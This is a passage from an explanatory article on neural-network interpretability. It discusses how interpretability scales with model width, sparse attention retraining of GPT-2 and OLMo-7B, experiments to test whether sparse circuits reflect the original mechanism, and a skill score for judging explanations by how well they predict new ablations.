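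The 35 models from Korznikov and colleagues come close to this design on a tiny scale. They share the same random seed and data order, and differ only in the width of their MLPs and in how many neurons can be active. In the dense models, the score for describing neurons rose with width:

| MLP width, relative to the residual stream | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| 4 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
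| 32 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |

If anything, neurons became slightly easier to describe in wider models. The evidence is limited because the experiment used only one seed. It also kept the number of layers and attention heads the same, so it can't show whether circuits of heads spread out as models grow.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, worked at a much larger scale, training models with and without an added module that represents human-understandable concepts over a thousandfold range of compute. With more compute, the models with the module predicted concepts more accurately and passed more of their output through those concepts. The drop in performance from adding the module did not grow with scale.

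This is good evidence that larger models don't have to be harder to interpret, but it doesn't show what happens in ordinary models. Madsen and colleagues designed the training to encourage interpretability, and the module sits between the transformer and its output. The attention heads and neurons before the module could still become more spread out.

### Sparse retraining

Another approach is to retrain a model so that it uses fewer connections, and study the simpler version. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) did this with GPT-2 small and OLMo-7B in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*. In every attention head, they gave each link between two tokens a gate that is either open or closed. They trained the models to close as many gates as possible while predicting text almost as well as before. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its links, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50.

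On a prompt that requires copying a sequence of letters, it took 61 heads to account for 90% of the original GPT-2's preference for the right letter. In the sparse version it took 9, and these had the clear attention pattern of induction heads. On other tasks with GPT-2 and OLMo-7B, the original models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times as many heads as the sparse ones.

The nine heads may be the core of the old mechanism, or training may have created a new one. Draye and colleagues say the model reorganises its connectivity. They changed all of GPT-2's weights and rewarded it for using fewer links, so a few heads could have taken over work that many heads had shared. Keeping the same output doesn't rule this out. In a toy example, they trained two small transformers to add two-digit numbers, one with a penalty on links and one without. Both added correctly, but attention was tidy in one and dispersed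 in the other.

The figure of 61 may also overstate the size of the original mechanism. Draye and colleagues ranked heads by their individual effects and then counted how many of the top-ranked heads they needed. If heads compensate for each other, this method ranks some important heads too low, and more heads must be counted to include them. The drop from 61 to 9 could therefore partly reflect a more accurate ranking in the sparse model.

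Several experiments could help to tell the two possibilities apart:

- **Compare the heads.** If the nine were a random selection from GPT-2's 144 heads, about four of them would be among the original 61. The chance that all nine would be is about 1 in 3,300. A large overlap would suggest that the training kept existing heads, although their functions could still have changed.
- **Ablate the nine in the original model.** If they are the core of the old mechanism, removing them there should do far more damage than removing nine other heads from the 61.
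- **Repeat the training.** A mechanism that was already present should lead to similar heads each time. If different runs choose different heads, the original probably had several ways to do the task, or the training builds new ones.
- **Train only the gates.** With all the other weights fixed, the model could only select from its existing connections. This would require a different design, because the gates now use the same queries and keys as the attention itself.

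Until such tests are done, the sparse model shows that nine heads can account for most of the copying, but not that the original GPT-2 relied on those nine.

### Predicting new interventions

Several explanations may fit all the existing measurements of a model. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* shows this with a network that has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes the exclusive-or of two inputs. The network contains 85 circuits that each give the right answer on their own. On average, each circuit has about 536 possible interpretations in terms of logic gates.

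When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks reduced the number, but adding tasks beyond about four did not reduce it further. Large language models perform many tasks, so an estimate based on their size alone may overstate the number of interpreted circuits.

Explanations that fit the same data can still predict different results for new interventions. Researchers can write down each prediction, run the intervention and compare the errors with those of a simpler explanation:

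$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{squared error of the proposed explanation}}{\text{squared error of the simpler one}}$$

A skill of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no improvement, and a negative value means that the simpler explanation did better.

Suppose ablating each of three heads alone has no effect. This fits at least three explanations: the heads do nothing, any one of them is enough, or any two are enough. Let the behaviour be worth 3 units, and suppose that one head really is enough:

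| Explanation | Predicted loss for each pair | Predicted loss for all three | Squared error | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The heads do nothing | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Any one is enough | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Any two are enough | 3 | 3 | 27 | −2 |
| **Measured result** | **0** | **3** | | |

The single ablations couldn't distinguish these explanations, but four new ablations do. If the original null result had been correct, none of the complicated explanations would have done better than the one in the first row.

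The data used to build the explanation must not include the new interventions. A formula with a separate term for each of the 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small could fit thousands of past ablations exactly and still predict new ones badly.

Some published explanations have passed weaker versions of this test. Wang and colleagues' account of how a model identifies indirect objects implied that repeating "Mary" would cause errors, and it did. Korznikov and colleagues studied why their model completes "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to" with "eat". They found a circuit of 11 neurons, including one that responds to hunger. When they set this neuron to minus five times its normal activity, "eat" became much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" became more likely. This result fits their account of the circuit, but knowing only that the neuron responds to hunger would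 lead to the same prediction. A stronger test would use an intervention for which the full circuit and that simpler explanation predict different results.

Sometimes no available intervention can distinguish between two explanations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* suggests that this may be acceptable if the aim is only to predict or control the model. Researchers who want to know which algorithm the model uses would need stricter criteria than the current ones.
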